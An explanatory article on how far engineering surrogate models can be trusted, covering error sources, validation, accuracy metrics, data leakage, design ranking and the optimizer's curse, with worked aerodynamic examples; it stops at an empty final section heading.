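# How far surrogate models in engineering design can be trusted: accuracy, data fidelity and the limits of extrapolation

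## What a surrogate model is and where its errors come from

A surrogate model, also called a metamodel or emulator, is a fast approximation of a slow engineering simulation. Engineers run the simulator on a limited set of designs, fit a mathematical function to the results, and use that function to predict the simulator's output for designs they have not run. The quantity of interest is the output the designer cares about, such as the peak stress in a bracket or the drag of a car.

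Surrogates can help an engineer search for a single best design, but much of their value lies in design exploration. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal of exploration as understanding how the design variables affect the quantity of interest, so that the knowledge also serves later designs. *Faster by Design* (Thumiger, Bartezzaghi and colleagues, 2026), a study by IBM Research and the racing-car maker Dallara, gives an example. The researchers varied the angle of the diffuser, the upward-sloping rear part of a car's floor. Drag rose over the whole range, while downforce levelled off beyond about 1.5 to 2 degrees, so the best ratio of downforce to drag lay between 1 and 2 degrees. Knowing the shape of this trade-off remains useful when a new circuit or regulation changes the acceptable amount of drag.

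This kind of exploration needs many evaluations, and simulators are too slow to supply them. An aerodynamic simulator divides the air around a body into millions of cells and solves equations of fluid motion across all of them. Ashton, Clark and colleagues (2026) report in *HiLiftAeroML* that 1,851 simulations of an airliner with its slats and flaps extended took an average of 432 GPU-hours each. Each run used 32 GPUs, so simulating a thousand designs one after another on that hardware would take about a year and a half. Thumiger and colleagues' surrogate produced the whole diffuser sweep in seconds on one GPU. They estimate that the equivalent simulations would take tens of thousands of core-hours.

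### How engineers build a surrogate

In the airliner project, the team first chose a set of sample designs. Eight variables defined each shape: a deflection angle and a gap setting for each of the inboard and outboard slats and flaps. The team chose 180 shapes by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each variable's range into as many equal slices as there are samples and places one sample in each slice. This covers each variable's range evenly, but 180 shapes are too few to cover the combinations of all eight variables evenly, since even a grid with only two values per variable would need 256.

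The simulations then covered each shape at ten angles of attack, making 1,800 cases, and used about 836,000 GPU-hours including meshing and data export. Training one pair of neural networks, one for the aircraft's surface and one for the surrounding air, on 1,260 of the cases took only 5,946 GPU-hours, roughly as many as fourteen simulations.

The team then tested the networks on 360 cases kept out of training. The error in surface pressure averaged 4.5% but reached 45% in the worst case. If the average had been too high for the purpose, the usual remedy would have been to simulate more designs and fit the networks again.

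The surrogate goes into use only after that, and its speed depends on how many points the engineer wants predicted. One pass over 200,000 surface points took 0.45 seconds. Predicting all of the roughly 140 million stored surface points took more than five minutes, which is still negligible compared with hundreds of GPU-hours.

### Polynomials, Gaussian processes and neural networks

The simulator is an unknown function y = f(x), where x lists the design variables and y is the quantity of interest. The surrogate is a second function meant to approximate f. Giacomini and Díez (2026), in *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems*, treat every surrogate as a choice of a type of function and a rule that defines a good fit.

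Polynomials are the oldest type of surrogate model. With n samples of a single variable, exactly one polynomial of degree n − 1 or lower passes through all of them, though it may swing widely between them. A least-squares fit uses a polynomial of a chosen lower degree and minimises the sum of the squared errors at the samples, so it generally misses each sample slightly. An engineer can interpret the fitted polynomial directly from its coefficients, but its shape may be too rigid to follow a complicated response.

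A Gaussian process makes a different assumption: that the outputs of two designs correlate more strongly the closer the designs lie. A formula called the kernel states how quickly the covariance falls with distance. Before any simulation, the engineer assumes a mean m₀ and a variance σ₀² for the output everywhere. After n simulations without noise, the prediction at a new design x has

mean(x) = m₀ + kᵀ C⁻¹ (y − m₀)

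variance(x) = σ₀² − kᵀ C⁻¹ k

Here y lists the simulated outputs, C is the n × n table of covariances between the sampled designs, and k lists the covariances between the new design and each sample.

An example with one sample shows how the formulas work. Suppose the assumed mean drag coefficient is 0.300 with a standard deviation of 0.010, and the simulation returned 0.290. At a design whose correlation with the sample is 0.8, the predicted mean moves 80% of the way from 0.300 to 0.290, which gives 0.292. The variance falls by 0.8², or 64%, which leaves a standard deviation of 0.006. At the sampled design, the prediction is exactly 0.290 with zero variance. Far from the sample, where the correlation is near zero, the prediction returns to the assumed 0.300 ± 0.010.

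The simulated outputs y do not appear in the second formula, so once the engineer has fixed the kernel, the variance depends only on where the samples lie. The variance therefore measures distance from the data under an assumed correlation and does not measure the simulator's accuracy.

Neural networks build the function from many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch between the network's predictions and the simulated data. A neural surrogate can predict a whole physical field as well as a single number. Thumiger and colleagues' network predicts pressure and friction at each of some 4.8 million points on the car's surface, and summing the resulting forces gives drag and downforce. A well-known theorem shows that a large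 enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, but not that training will find the right weights.

The choice of surrogate model usually depends on the amount of data. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) states that Gaussian processes work best with few inputs, a single output and little data, and become impractical on large datasets unless the modeller approximates them. Neural networks can handle many inputs but need many samples.

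### What "trustworthy" means in design exploration

Palar and colleagues propose calling a surrogate for design exploration trustworthy if it is accurate and reliable enough to yield meaningful design insight, and if its users know its limits. They contrast this with medicine and law, where people call a model trustworthy when its users can understand why and how it reached a decision. They ask the builder to disclose, in particular, the fidelity of the data, meaning how closely the data source reproduces the real system, and the domain the data cover, so that nobody extrapolates too far without noticing.

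Although the survey is about explainable AI, it gives explanation only a supporting role, with good reason. An explanation of a surrogate describes how the surrogate behaves, so if the training simulations put flow separation in the wrong place, even a perfect explanation will describe the wrong physics. An engineer who doubts a drag prediction can also run the simulator or build a physical model and test it, an option that a patient or a defendant usually lacks.

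Jakeman and colleagues similarly separate "trustworthy AI", which concerns ethics and social effects, from trust in scientific models, which they base on mathematical rigour, physical consistency and computational reliability. But in the last of their sixteen recommendations, they ask modellers to explain how a model arrives at its predictions, so the two kinds of trust differ mainly in emphasis.

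The definition leaves open whether a surrogate should match the real system or the simulator. Palar and colleagues equate accuracy with closeness to the "ground truth" and say it depends on both the fidelity of the data and the assumptions in the model. Data fidelity can only matter here if "ground truth" means the real system. Thumiger and colleagues, like most people who train neural surrogates, use the term for the simulator's output. A surrogate can be very accurate by one of these standards and quite inaccurate by the other.

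### Three errors between a prediction and reality

A hypothetical but realistic car has a drag coefficient of 0.280 on the road. The drag coefficient is a dimensionless measure of air resistance, and engineers express differences in it in drag counts of 0.0001 each.

| | Drag coefficient | Change from the row above | Name of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real car | 0.280 | | |
| Exact solution of the chosen equations | 0.288 | +0.008 | model-form error |
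| Value the simulator computes | 0.291 | +0.003 | numerical error |
| Value the surrogate predicts | 0.289 | −0.002 | approximation error |

The surrogate's prediction differs from the simulator's by 0.002, or 20 counts, and from the real car's value by 0.009, or 90 counts. A benchmark that scores surrogates against held-out simulations measures only the first difference, so it would show an error of 0.7% when the error against the real car is 3.2%. Thumiger and colleagues report an average drag error of 0.6% on their racing car, which is also measured against the simulator.

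Model-form error comes from solving the wrong equations. The exact equations of fluid motion are known, but Ashton, Brandstetter and Mishra (2025) point out in *Fluid Intelligence* that the computation needed to resolve every turbulent eddy grows with the cube of the Reynolds number, a measure that rises with speed and size. This is infeasible for real cars and aircraft, so engineers solve simplified equations with a turbulence model, which makes the simulation differ from the real flow. Differences between the simulated shape and the built one are best classed as model-form error too. For instance, the airliner team replaced the brackets and fairings of the physical wind-tunnel models with simplified parts that could follow the moving flaps.

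Numerical error arises because the simulator solves even the chosen equations only approximately. The best-known source is the mesh of cells, and this error shrinks as the cells get smaller. The airfoil experiments in *Compute-optimal data scaling for neural surrogates via multi-fidelity training* (2026) used meshes of 5,200 to 212,000 nodes. Doubling the number of nodes roughly halved the error in the flow field. The error in lift fell at a similar rate, but the error in drag fell substantially more slowly. Similarly, refining the meshes in the airliner simulations hardly changed lift but brought drag and pitching moment much closer to the wind-tunnel values.

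Unsteady flow adds a second numerical source of error, because the simulator must average a fluctuating result over a finite time. Sharpe, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) compared the two halves of each averaging period in *AeroZoo*, a collection of 3,815 simulated flows. In about a quarter of the flows, the halves differed by more than the tolerance, which was 2% for forces. A surrogate trained on such flows learns from values that would have been different if the simulation had run longer.

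Approximation error is the error that the surrogate itself adds. Part of it comes from having too few samples. On the airliner data, one network's average surface-pressure error rose from 4.5% with 1,260 training cases to 13% with 210 and 42% with 35, though the length of training also varied and may account for some of the rise. Another part comes from imperfect training. Using a larger network often doesn't solve the problem. On a public dataset of 500 variants of one car, Sharpe and colleagues increased a network from 20 million to 354 million parameters and its surface-pressure error changed by less than 3%, whereas each doubling of the training cases cut the error by about 12%.

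Whether the surrogate's approximation error or the simulator's own error is larger depends on the range of shapes and conditions the surrogate has to cover. On AeroZoo, which has seven families of shapes and eight kinds of surroundings, the best network's error in mean air velocity was 8.2% of the inlet speed. That is about six times the change produced by refining the mesh, so the surrogate clearly contributed more error than the simulator. For a narrow family such as Dallara's parametric car, an approximation error near half a percent may well be smaller than the simulator's own error.

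More training data of the same kind can reduce only the approximation error. The other two errors are already in every training value, so a surrogate that fits the data perfectly reproduces them in full. In the example, the surrogate is 90 counts off the real car and its simulator is 110 counts off, because the surrogate's approximation error happens to have the opposite sign and cancels part of the simulator's error. Eliminating the approximation error would improve the surrogate's benchmark score but make its prediction of the real car 20 counts worse. Reducing that error is still worthwhile, since on the next design the errors may add up. But because errors can cancel, a good match with one measurement is little evidence of how large each error is.

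### Verification and validation

Outside invented examples, nobody knows the exact solution of the chosen equations (0.288 in the example here), so engineers have to estimate the errors through two separate activities, verification and validation. In verification they check whether the program solves its equations correctly, and in validation they check whether those equations describe reality well enough for the purpose. Jakeman and colleagues adapt both activities from decades of practice with ordinary simulators.

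Verification begins with problems whose exact answers are known, which exposes programming mistakes. For realistic problems, a common method is to refine the mesh and extrapolate. Suppose the simulator returned 0.300 on a coarse mesh and 0.291 on one with cells half as wide. If halving the width cuts the error to a quarter, as it should for many standard methods, the drop of 0.009 is three quarters of the coarse-mesh error. The remaining quarter is 0.003, so the exact solution lies near 0.288. If the error only halves, another 0.009 remains and the estimate becomes 0.282. Because drag converges slowly, an engineer who assumes the faster rate will understate the numerical error and wrongly attribute the difference to the equations.

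Surrogates are harder to verify because, for most neural networks, no theory predicts how fast the error should fall as training data are added. Developers usually report the error on one held-out test set. Jakeman and colleagues consider this insufficient and ask developers to repeat the test with different training samples and random starting weights, to show how much of the score was due to chance.

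Validation requires measurements of the real system that were not used in training or calibration. It can be confused with the "validation set" in machine learning, which is a group of examples set aside for choosing between versions of a model. AeroZoo's standard split has 2,011 training, 290 validation and 515 test cases, but all of them are simulations, so a surrogate can do well on all three sets without ever having been compared with wind-tunnel measurements.

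The order of the two activities also matters. If the mesh error in the example had been −0.008 instead of +0.003, the simulator would have returned exactly 0.280 and matched the road value, but only because two errors of 80 counts cancelled, which verification would have exposed.

Real validation data tend to be scarce. For the airliner, measurements at the simulated conditions existed for only one landing configuration, at three angles of attack. The simulated forces agreed reasonably well with them, but the team warns that this does not establish the same accuracy for all 180 shapes. Dallara's engineers checked every simulated configuration against the load trends they expected, which catches gross mistakes but relies on judgement rather than measurement. Thumiger and colleagues plan to adjust their surrogate with wind-tunnel and track data to correct known weaknesses of the simulator,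 such as its handling of separated flow. Jakeman and colleagues tie validation to the intended use, so the model's users have to decide how close the agreement must be. For example, a surrogate may be good enough to show where downforce levels off but too coarse to choose between two nearly equal wings.

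## How accurate a surrogate must be to support a design conclusion

The accuracy a surrogate needs depends on what the engineer wants to conclude from it. Before testing Thumiger and colleagues' network, Dallara's engineers set a looser "usability" limit on its drag error for trying out concepts and a stricter limit for replacing the simulator in some design phases. The network met the looser limit on all 20 parts of the car and the stricter one on 18. The limits are confidential, so other teams have to work out their own, and the usual accuracy scores do not directly show whether a surrogate is accurate enough for a given conclusion.

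### Four measures of error

Suppose an engineer has n test designs with simulated values yᵢ and predictions ŷᵢ. The root-mean-square error, or RMSE, is

RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² ]

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) has the same units as the quantity of interest, so an engineer can compare it directly with the differences that matter to the design. But it averages over all the test designs, so very different patterns of error can give the same value. A surrogate that is off by 14 drag counts on every design has an RMSE of 14 counts, and so does one that is exact on 99 designs and off by 140 counts on the hundredth.

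The coefficient of determination, R², compares the surrogate with the crudest possible alternative, which is to predict the mean ȳ for every design:

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

A perfect surrogate has an R² of 1, and one no better than predicting the mean has an R² of 0. R² measures the surrogate's error relative to the spread of drag across the test designs, so it depends on both the designs and the surrogate. An RMSE of 14 counts gives an R² of 0.98 if drag varies between designs with a standard deviation of 100 counts, but only about 0.5 if the standard deviation is 20. An engineer refining a nearly finished car compares designs with a similarly narrow spread, so an R² from a broad test set will greatly overstate how well the surrogate predicts the differences between them.

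R² can be even less informative for whole fields. Thumiger and colleagues calculate it over all the points on the car's surface. Pressure differs greatly between the nose and the tail of any car, so a surrogate could get a high R² by predicting the same average pressure pattern for every design, and be useless for comparing them. The four networks they tested had pressure R² values between 0.968 and 0.987, while their average drag errors ranged from 4.0% down to 0.6%.

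Developers also report the relative field error, which is the size of the error field divided by the size of the true field. This ratio depends on where the scale's zero is set. At the 50 m/s used for the racing car, the dynamic pressure is about 1,530 pascals. An error of 150 pascals is 10% of that but only 0.15% of atmospheric pressure, so measuring pressure from vacuum would make the same surrogate look far more accurate. The relative error of a single quantity, such as lift, has a similar problem when the true value is near zero. *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions* (Kirsch, Rider and Fathi, 2024) compared an airfoil surrogate with wind-tunnel measurements. The surrogate's relative error was below 20% over most of the range but larger near zero angle of attack, where lift almost vanishes. A relative field error also doesn't show where on the surface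 the errors lie, which determines whether they cancel or add up in the drag.

The maximum error over the test set shows the occasional bad prediction that an average hides, such as the 45% worst case among the airliner predictions. However, it covers only the designs tested, so testing more designs could raise it but not lower it.

### Testing on designs the surrogate has not seen

All four measures must be computed on designs not used in training, since a Gaussian process fitted to noise-free data has zero error at the points it was trained on. If simulations are plentiful, the engineer can set some aside as a test set. If they are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. The engineer divides the data into k groups, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats until each group has been used for testing. Kirsch and colleagues used ten groups, repeated the procedure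 three times, and found an RMSE of about 0.0006 in lift coefficient. Most of the surrogate's error against the wind tunnel measurements came from the simulator, and cross-validation on simulated data cannot detect that error.

Both methods assume that the test designs are as new to the surrogate as the designs it will be used on. Engineering datasets can easily break this assumption because they contain near-duplicates. The airliner data have ten angles of attack for each shape. If a random 70% of the cases were used for training, a typical test case would have about six other angles of the same shape in the training set. The surrogate could then score well by interpolating between angles, although the designer wants predictions for new shapes. Keeping all ten angles of a shape on the same side of the split avoids this. The racing-car data have six operating conditions per configuration,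 which should also be kept together.

In an extreme case, a surrogate might simply copy the drag of the most similar training design. If every test design has a near-twin in the training set whose drag typically differs by 5 counts, and drag has a standard deviation of 100 counts across the test set, this surrogate has an R² of 0.9975. On new designs whose drag is unrelated to that of their nearest training designs, its typical error would be 141 counts and its R² would be −1.

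This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test set reaches the training. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) lists leakage among the common pitfalls and cites a survey of reproducibility problems in 294 articles across 17 fields. Kirsch and colleagues included one test that avoids it. They trained the surrogate at Reynolds numbers of 2, 6 and 8.95 million, then compared its predictions with measurements at 4 million, where they had run no simulations. It was about as accurate there as at the Reynolds numbers used in training.

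### Choosing the better of two designs

If drag across a set of cars has a standard deviation of 100 counts, a surrogate with an R² of 0.98 on properly held-out designs has a typical error of about 14 counts. The unexplained 2% of the variance is 0.02 × 100² = 200, and the square root of that is 14.1.

Now suppose that design A truly has 10 counts less drag than design B. The surrogate ranks them correctly unless its errors reverse the difference. If the errors on both designs average zero, have the same standard deviation σ and have a correlation of ρ, the error in the predicted difference has

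variance = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance is 400, so the standard deviation is 20 counts, twice the true difference of 10 counts. If the errors are also normally distributed, the chance of a correct ranking is Φ(10/20), or 69%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is only 19 percentage points better than a coin toss, even though the surrogate has an R² of 0.98. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls to 40 and the standard deviation to 6.3 counts, and the chance of a correct ranking rises to 94%.

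| Correlation of the errors | Typical error in the difference | Chance of ranking a 10-count difference correctly | Difference ranked correctly 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 counts | 69% | 33 counts |
| 0.5 | 14 counts | 76% | 23 counts |
| 0.9 | 6.3 counts | 94% | 10 counts |

A surrogate's errors on similar designs tend to correlate because the designs share many features. If two cars have the same front end, the surrogate's error on the front end largely cancels when the engineer subtracts one prediction from the other. If the errors were uncorrelated, the surrogate would need an R² of about 0.998 to correctly rank two designs 10 counts apart 95% of the time.

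RMSE and R² do not measure the correlation between a surrogate's errors on similar designs, because they treat each design separately. An engineer can estimate it from pairs of similar held-out designs by comparing the predicted differences with the simulated ones. For example, if the errors in those differences have a standard deviation of 8 counts, then ρ = 1 − 8²/400 = 0.84.

Assuming a high correlation without such a test would be risky. Thumiger and colleagues' network tends to smooth out sharp features, and it underestimates the steepest pressure changes around a vortex on the front splitter. If a modification works mainly by altering such a feature, the surrogate may miss most of its effect, leaving an error in the difference nearly as large as the difference itself. Also, when engineers use a surrogate to pick the best of many designs, part of the winner's lead often comes from a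 favourable error.

### Absolute values, trends and optima

Errors do not cancel in an absolute prediction as they can in a comparison between designs. If a car's drag coefficient must stay below 0.290 and the surrogate predicts 0.288, the margin is 20 counts, or about 1.4 times the surrogate's typical error, which does not include the simulator's own error.

The direction of a trend is usually easier to establish than an absolute value. A constant error of 50 counts would ruin an absolute prediction but would only shift the whole curve up or down. An error that changes along the curve can reverse the trend. If it drifts by −30 counts from one end to the other, a true rise of 20 counts appears as a fall of 10. Querying more points does not average this drift away, because the surrogate's errors at neighbouring points are nearly the same, so a curve through a thousand predictions is hardly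 better evidence than one through ten.

The location of an optimum is harder to establish, because performance is nearly flat around it. Suppose drag increases as c(x − x₀)² when a component's angle x moves away from its best value x₀, with c equal to 1 count per square degree, and the surrogate's error changes by 2 counts per degree. The predicted optimum is then off by 2/(2c), or one degree. Because of the same flatness, choosing that angle adds only one count of drag. It therefore makes sense to report a range, as Thumiger and colleagues did when they placed the best diffuser angle between 1 and 2 degrees.

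### Extracting design insight

With a dozen design variables, nobody can look at every curve, so engineers use explanation methods to summarise the surrogate's behaviour. In a small example that can illustrate the main methods, a is the angle of a car's spoiler and b is the car's ride height. Each is either low (−1) or high (+1), and all four combinations are equally common. The surrogate predicts that drag differs from the average by 30a + 20b + 10ab counts.

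Sensitivity indices divide the variance, here 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,400, among the variables and their interactions. The spoiler alone accounts for 900, so its first-order Sobol' index is 64%. Ride height alone accounts for 29%, and the interaction between the two accounts for the remaining 7%. A total Sobol' index adds a variable's interactions to its own effect, which gives 71% for the spoiler and 36% for ride height. These indices rank the variables but do not show whether raising one increases or reduces drag.

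A partial dependence plot shows how a surrogate's average prediction changes with one variable. To draw it for the spoiler, the engineer sets the spoiler to low in every design and averages the predicted drag, then does the same for high. The average rises by 60 counts. This hides the interaction between spoiler and ride height, because the rise is 40 counts at low ride height and 80 at high. Individual conditional expectation curves, which plot a separate line for each design, show both rises.

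Shapley values explain a single prediction. When the spoiler and ride height variables are both high, predicted drag is 60 counts above average. If the spoiler is specified first, it accounts for 30 of those counts. If ride height is specified first, it accounts for 20, which leaves 40 for the spoiler. The spoiler's Shapley value is the average of 30 and 40, or 35 counts, and ride height gets the other 25.

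*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (Saves, Palar and colleagues, 2025) applies these methods to the fuel mass of a hybrid-electric airliner concept with 12 design variables. A Gaussian process trained on 300 simulations had an RMSE of 1.42% on another 700. Fan pressure ratio and wing sweep angle had the most influence on fuel mass. Fuel mass fell as sweep increased to about 30 degrees and then rose, and the effect of sweep was stronger at high fan pressure ratios. An engineer could use these results in later designs.

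The surrogate's R² limits how wrong such a ranking can be. A first-order index comes from averaging the surrogate over all the other variables, and averaging cannot increase the root-mean-square error, so the square root of the index can be off by at most √(1 − R²). This assumes that the inputs are independent, the test set represents the whole design space and the index is a share of the simulator's variance. For an R² of 0.98, the limit is 0.14. A variable that truly accounts for 50% of the variance could then appear to account for between 32% and 72%, and one that accounts for 1% could appear to account for between 0 and 6%. These are worst cases, but they show why a fairly accurate surrogate can identify the dominant variables and still be unreliable about the minor ones. In the airliner study, four variables together contributed less than 1% of the explained importance. The plots for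 such negligible variables sometimes both rose and fell. Saves and colleagues advise against interpreting this pattern, since it probably comes from the surrogate.

### Explanations describe the surrogate

Since these explanations describe the surrogate, an engineer would ideally check them against the simulator, but this is rarely feasible. Shapley values can take thousands of evaluations per design, and each run of the airliner simulator took two to five minutes. Even on the surrogate, one exact Shapley analysis took about 1.2 hours.

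Two surrogates can be equally accurate and still give different explanations. Saves and colleagues therefore score how well different surrogates agree on the ranking of the variables. For the airliner, they also retrained the surrogate on 100 random subsamples, each with about 63% of the training designs, to see how much the importance values varied. Disagreement between surrogates is a clear warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because they all learn from the same simulations and will inherit the simulations' faults. For instance, the position of the airliner's turbine engines had only a moderate effect on fuel mass, but the team suspects that their simplified simulator understates this effect.

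Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Partial dependence changes one variable and holds the others fixed, which is reasonable if the variables are independent. They are nearly independent by construction in a Latin hypercube sample, but not in a manufacturer's archive of past cars. Suppose the archive contains small cars 3.6 metres long with a wheelbase of 2.4 metres, and limousines 5.2 metres long with a wheelbase of 3.2 metres. To find the average drag at a length of 3.6 metres, the method sets every car to that length but keeps its original wheelbase. With wheels 0.65 metres across, a limousine's wheelbase needs a car at least 3.85 metres long, so the wheels would stick out beyond the bodywork. The surrogate still returns a drag value for this impossible car, and the plot includes it in the average.

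The archive also cannot show which of the two variables affects drag. A surrogate in which drag depends only on length may fit the data as well as one in which it depends only on wheelbase, even though the two produce completely different plots.

Palar and colleagues suggest accumulated local effects for correlated inputs. This method would take only the cars between, say, 4.0 and 4.1 metres long, calculate the average change in the prediction across that interval, and then add up the averages from all the intervals. It stays close to designs that exist, though it cannot separate two variables that always change together. Shapley values do not necessarily avoid the problem, since many implementations also combine inputs unrealistically.

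### Published comparisons and fair baselines

A surrogate's speed should be compared with that of a simulation with the same error, because an engineer can always make a simulator faster by accepting a coarser mesh. A surrogate that is a thousand times faster than a very accurate simulation may be barely faster than a coarser simulation that matches the surrogate's error.

McGreivy and Hakim examined 76 articles claiming that machine learning had outperformed a standard method for solving fluid equations. They required each comparison to be made at equal accuracy or equal runtime, and against an efficient standard method. Sixty of the articles, or 79%, failed at least one requirement. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method performed better in seven. One speed-up fell from a factor of about 1,000 to 7, and a network reported as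 24 times faster was ten times slower. Their review covered articles up to April 2023 and excluded RANS simulations and surrogates that predict only overall quantities, so it doesn't directly test surrogates that predict a car's drag.

*Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (Huang and Stuart, 2026) compared neural networks with standard solvers on three benchmarks, including a RANS simulation of vehicles. It did not count the computation used for training, which favours the networks. In all three benchmarks, the networks were considerably faster at low to moderate accuracy, but the standard solvers were faster when the required accuracy was high. For the vehicles, much of the time saved came from predicting only the surface pressure and not the air flow around the car. These results support using surrogates for early exploration, where moderate accuracy is often enough.

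The advantage also depends on how much computation the simulation needs. In *Solver-as-Teacher* (2026), the solver was up to 36 times faster than the surrogate on problems that needed little computation, while the surrogate was about 3 times faster on the problem that needed the most. Zhang, Marwah and Roberts (2026), in *Breakeven complexity*, likewise found that neural solvers compare better as problems get harder.

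Structural design has the same inflated speed claims as fluid dynamics. Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, retested machine-learning methods that decide where to place material in a structure. The published timings for one method implied a 134-fold speed-up over a conventional program. Running both programs on the same computer reduced this to 79, and replacing the conventional program with an efficient version reduced it to 19. Stopping that version as soon as its design was as stiff as the machine-learning design reduced it to 3.5. A second method was slower than the conventional program in all six problems tested. But two of six further methods kept their advantage against a fair baseline.

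None of these speed-ups includes the computing time needed to generate the training data. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) notes that a surrogate trained on N new simulations must answer more than N queries before it saves time overall. For the airliner, training added less than 1% to the computing time of the 1,800 simulations, so the surrogate breaks even at just over 1,800 queries. A team comparing fifty shapes at one angle of attack would therefore save time by simulating them directly. Testing every combination of only three values for each of the eight shape variables would take 6,561 predictions, enough to justify training the surrogate.

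## Why the design a surrogate ranks best is often overrated

An engineer with a surrogate's predictions for thousands of designs usually looks first at the design with the best one. That prediction is likely to be too optimistic, because a design can rank first by being overrated as well as by being good. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect and showed that the chosen option should turn out worse on average than its estimate, even when the estimates are unbiased.

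### How choosing the best favours lucky errors

Suppose ten cars have the same drag, and the surrogate's prediction for each is equally likely to be 14 counts too high or 14 counts too low, independently of the others. The average error is zero, but the engineer picks a car with the lowest prediction. That prediction is 14 counts too low unless all ten are too high, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. The winning car's drag is no harder to predict than the others', but the predictions differ only in their errors, so the engineer has chosen the car by its error.

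If the errors are normally distributed, the effect grows with the number of candidates. In Smith and Winkler's example of three equally good options, the winner looks 0.85 standard deviations too good on average. That is 12 counts for the surrogate with an R² of 0.98, whose errors have a standard deviation of 14.1 counts. Among 1,000 equally good designs with independent errors, the average rises to 3.24 standard deviations, or 46 counts, and among a million it rises to 69 counts.

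The effect is much weaker when the designs truly differ. Suppose true drag has a standard deviation of s across the pool, the errors have a standard deviation of σ, and the two are normally distributed and independent of each other. A formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) then becomes

average overstatement = κσ² / √(s² + σ²)

where κ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, or 3.24 for 1,000 designs. With s at 100 counts, the overstatement is only about 6 counts. An error of 14 counts rarely lifts a mediocre design past one that is 100 counts better, so the winner is mostly there on merit.

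The table applies the formula to pools of 1,000 designs. It measures each saving in drag from the average of the pool.

| Standard deviation of true drag | Winner's predicted saving | Winner's true saving | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 counts | 327 | 321 | 6 |
| 50 counts | 168 | 156 | 12 |
| 20 counts | 79 | 53 | 26 |
| 10 counts | 56 | 19 | 37 |
| 0 counts | 46 | 0 | 46 |

A search tends to move down this table. As the engineer discards poor designs and generates new ones near the leaders, the true differences between designs shrink, but the surrogate's errors may stay as large. When the true standard deviation falls to 10 counts, two thirds of the winner's predicted saving is error. The choice also gets worse. The best design in that pool would save 32 counts, but the winner saves only 19.

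Smith and Winkler found the same pattern with three options. The expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations when the options lie one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they lie three apart (Smith and Winkler, 2007, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*). Their original paper gave the first figure as 0.22 because of a simulation mistake, which made the disappointment seem to shrink much faster than it does as the options move apart.

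These figures assume independent errors, but errors on similar designs tend to be correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the part of the error that differs between designs has a standard deviation of 4.5 counts. The overstatement in the 10-count row then falls from 37 counts to 6, although the shared part still shifts all the predictions up or down together. The danger is therefore greatest when the top candidates perform almost equally but differ in features whose effects the surrogate predicts poorly.

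Selection can mislead even with a single candidate. Suppose a modification truly adds 14 counts of drag, the error in the predicted change has a standard deviation of 14 counts, and the engineer keeps the modification only if the surrogate predicts a saving. The surrogate will predict a saving 16% of the time. In those cases it underestimates the change in drag by an average of 21 counts, so the engineer sees a predicted saving of about 7 counts and gets an increase of 14.

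Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate towards what the engineer expected beforehand. In the table, this means multiplying each predicted saving by s²/(s² + σ²). When s is 10 counts, the factor is one third, so the predicted 56 counts become the correct 19. A Gaussian process already makes this adjustment if its assumed mean, variance and kernel are right. But if the factor is the same for every design, the adjustment corrects the winner's predicted saving without changing the ranking.

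### High accuracy can accompany the worst choice

In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) studied how far a surrogate's accuracy protects against bad selections. They call the design that a surrogate ranks first in a pool its champion. They measure the loss from choosing the champion by regret, which is the true value of the best design in the pool minus the true value of the champion.

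Their first theorem shows that a surrogate can have an R² arbitrarily close to 1 and still rank the worst design first. Suppose half of 1,000 designs are worth 1 and the other half are worth 0. A surrogate predicts every value exactly, except that it predicts 1.1 for one of the designs worth 0. Its R² is 0.995, but it ranks that design first. A surrogate with a very poor R² can also pick the best design. If two designs are worth 0 and 1 and the surrogate predicts 0 and 3, its R² is −7, but it ranks them correctly.

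RMSE has the same weakness. Suppose 99 of 100 cars have equal drag and the other has 30 counts less. A surrogate that is off by 14 counts on every car, whether too high or too low, still ranks the best car first, because that car's predicted drag is at least 2 counts below any other. A surrogate that is exact on 99 cars but predicts drag 140 counts too low for one of the equal cars also has an RMSE of 14 counts, yet it ranks that car first.

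Ma and Zhao also prove a limit on how overrated a champion can be on average. If the errors average zero and extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected over-prediction is at most

2σ√(ln N)

For σ = 14 counts and N = 1,000, the bound is 74 counts. This is higher than the 46 counts calculated above because the bound holds for any spread of true values and any correlation between the errors. It grows slowly with the size of the pool, and Ma and Zhao show that in the worst case the actual over-prediction grows at the same rate.

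However, the bound does not cover systematic errors, which can be far more damaging. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) analyses a model of the wrong shape fitted to unlimited data. Its formula applies, for example, to a wing whose downforce rises in proportion to its angle over the first 99.5% of the range, then falls linearly to zero at the end. The best-fitting straight line through the origin has an R² of 0.98. This line places the best angle at the end of the range, where it predicts 99.75% of the wing's peak downforce but the wing produces none. More simulations spread over the same range would not change this.

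### What a surrogate can safely decide

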